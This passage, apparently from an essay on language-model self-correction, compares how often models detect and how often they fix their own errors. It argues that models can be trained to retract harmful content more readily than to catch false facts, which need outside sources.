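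Detecting an error doesn't guarantee a good correction. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Asking the models to locate the error first lowered their correction rates to 15.5% and 12.8%, respectively. This could be a problem for methods that require the model to state a rollback depth, although these models had no training in that task.

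The objection therefore seems stronger for false statements than for harmful content. A model often has enough knowledge to recognise dangerous instructions even after it has started to write them, and the RLBF results suggest that training can make it retract them reliably. But a model that has learned a wrong date will probably still treat it as correct after writing it. Detecting that kind of error takes outside information, such as a source document or a search result.
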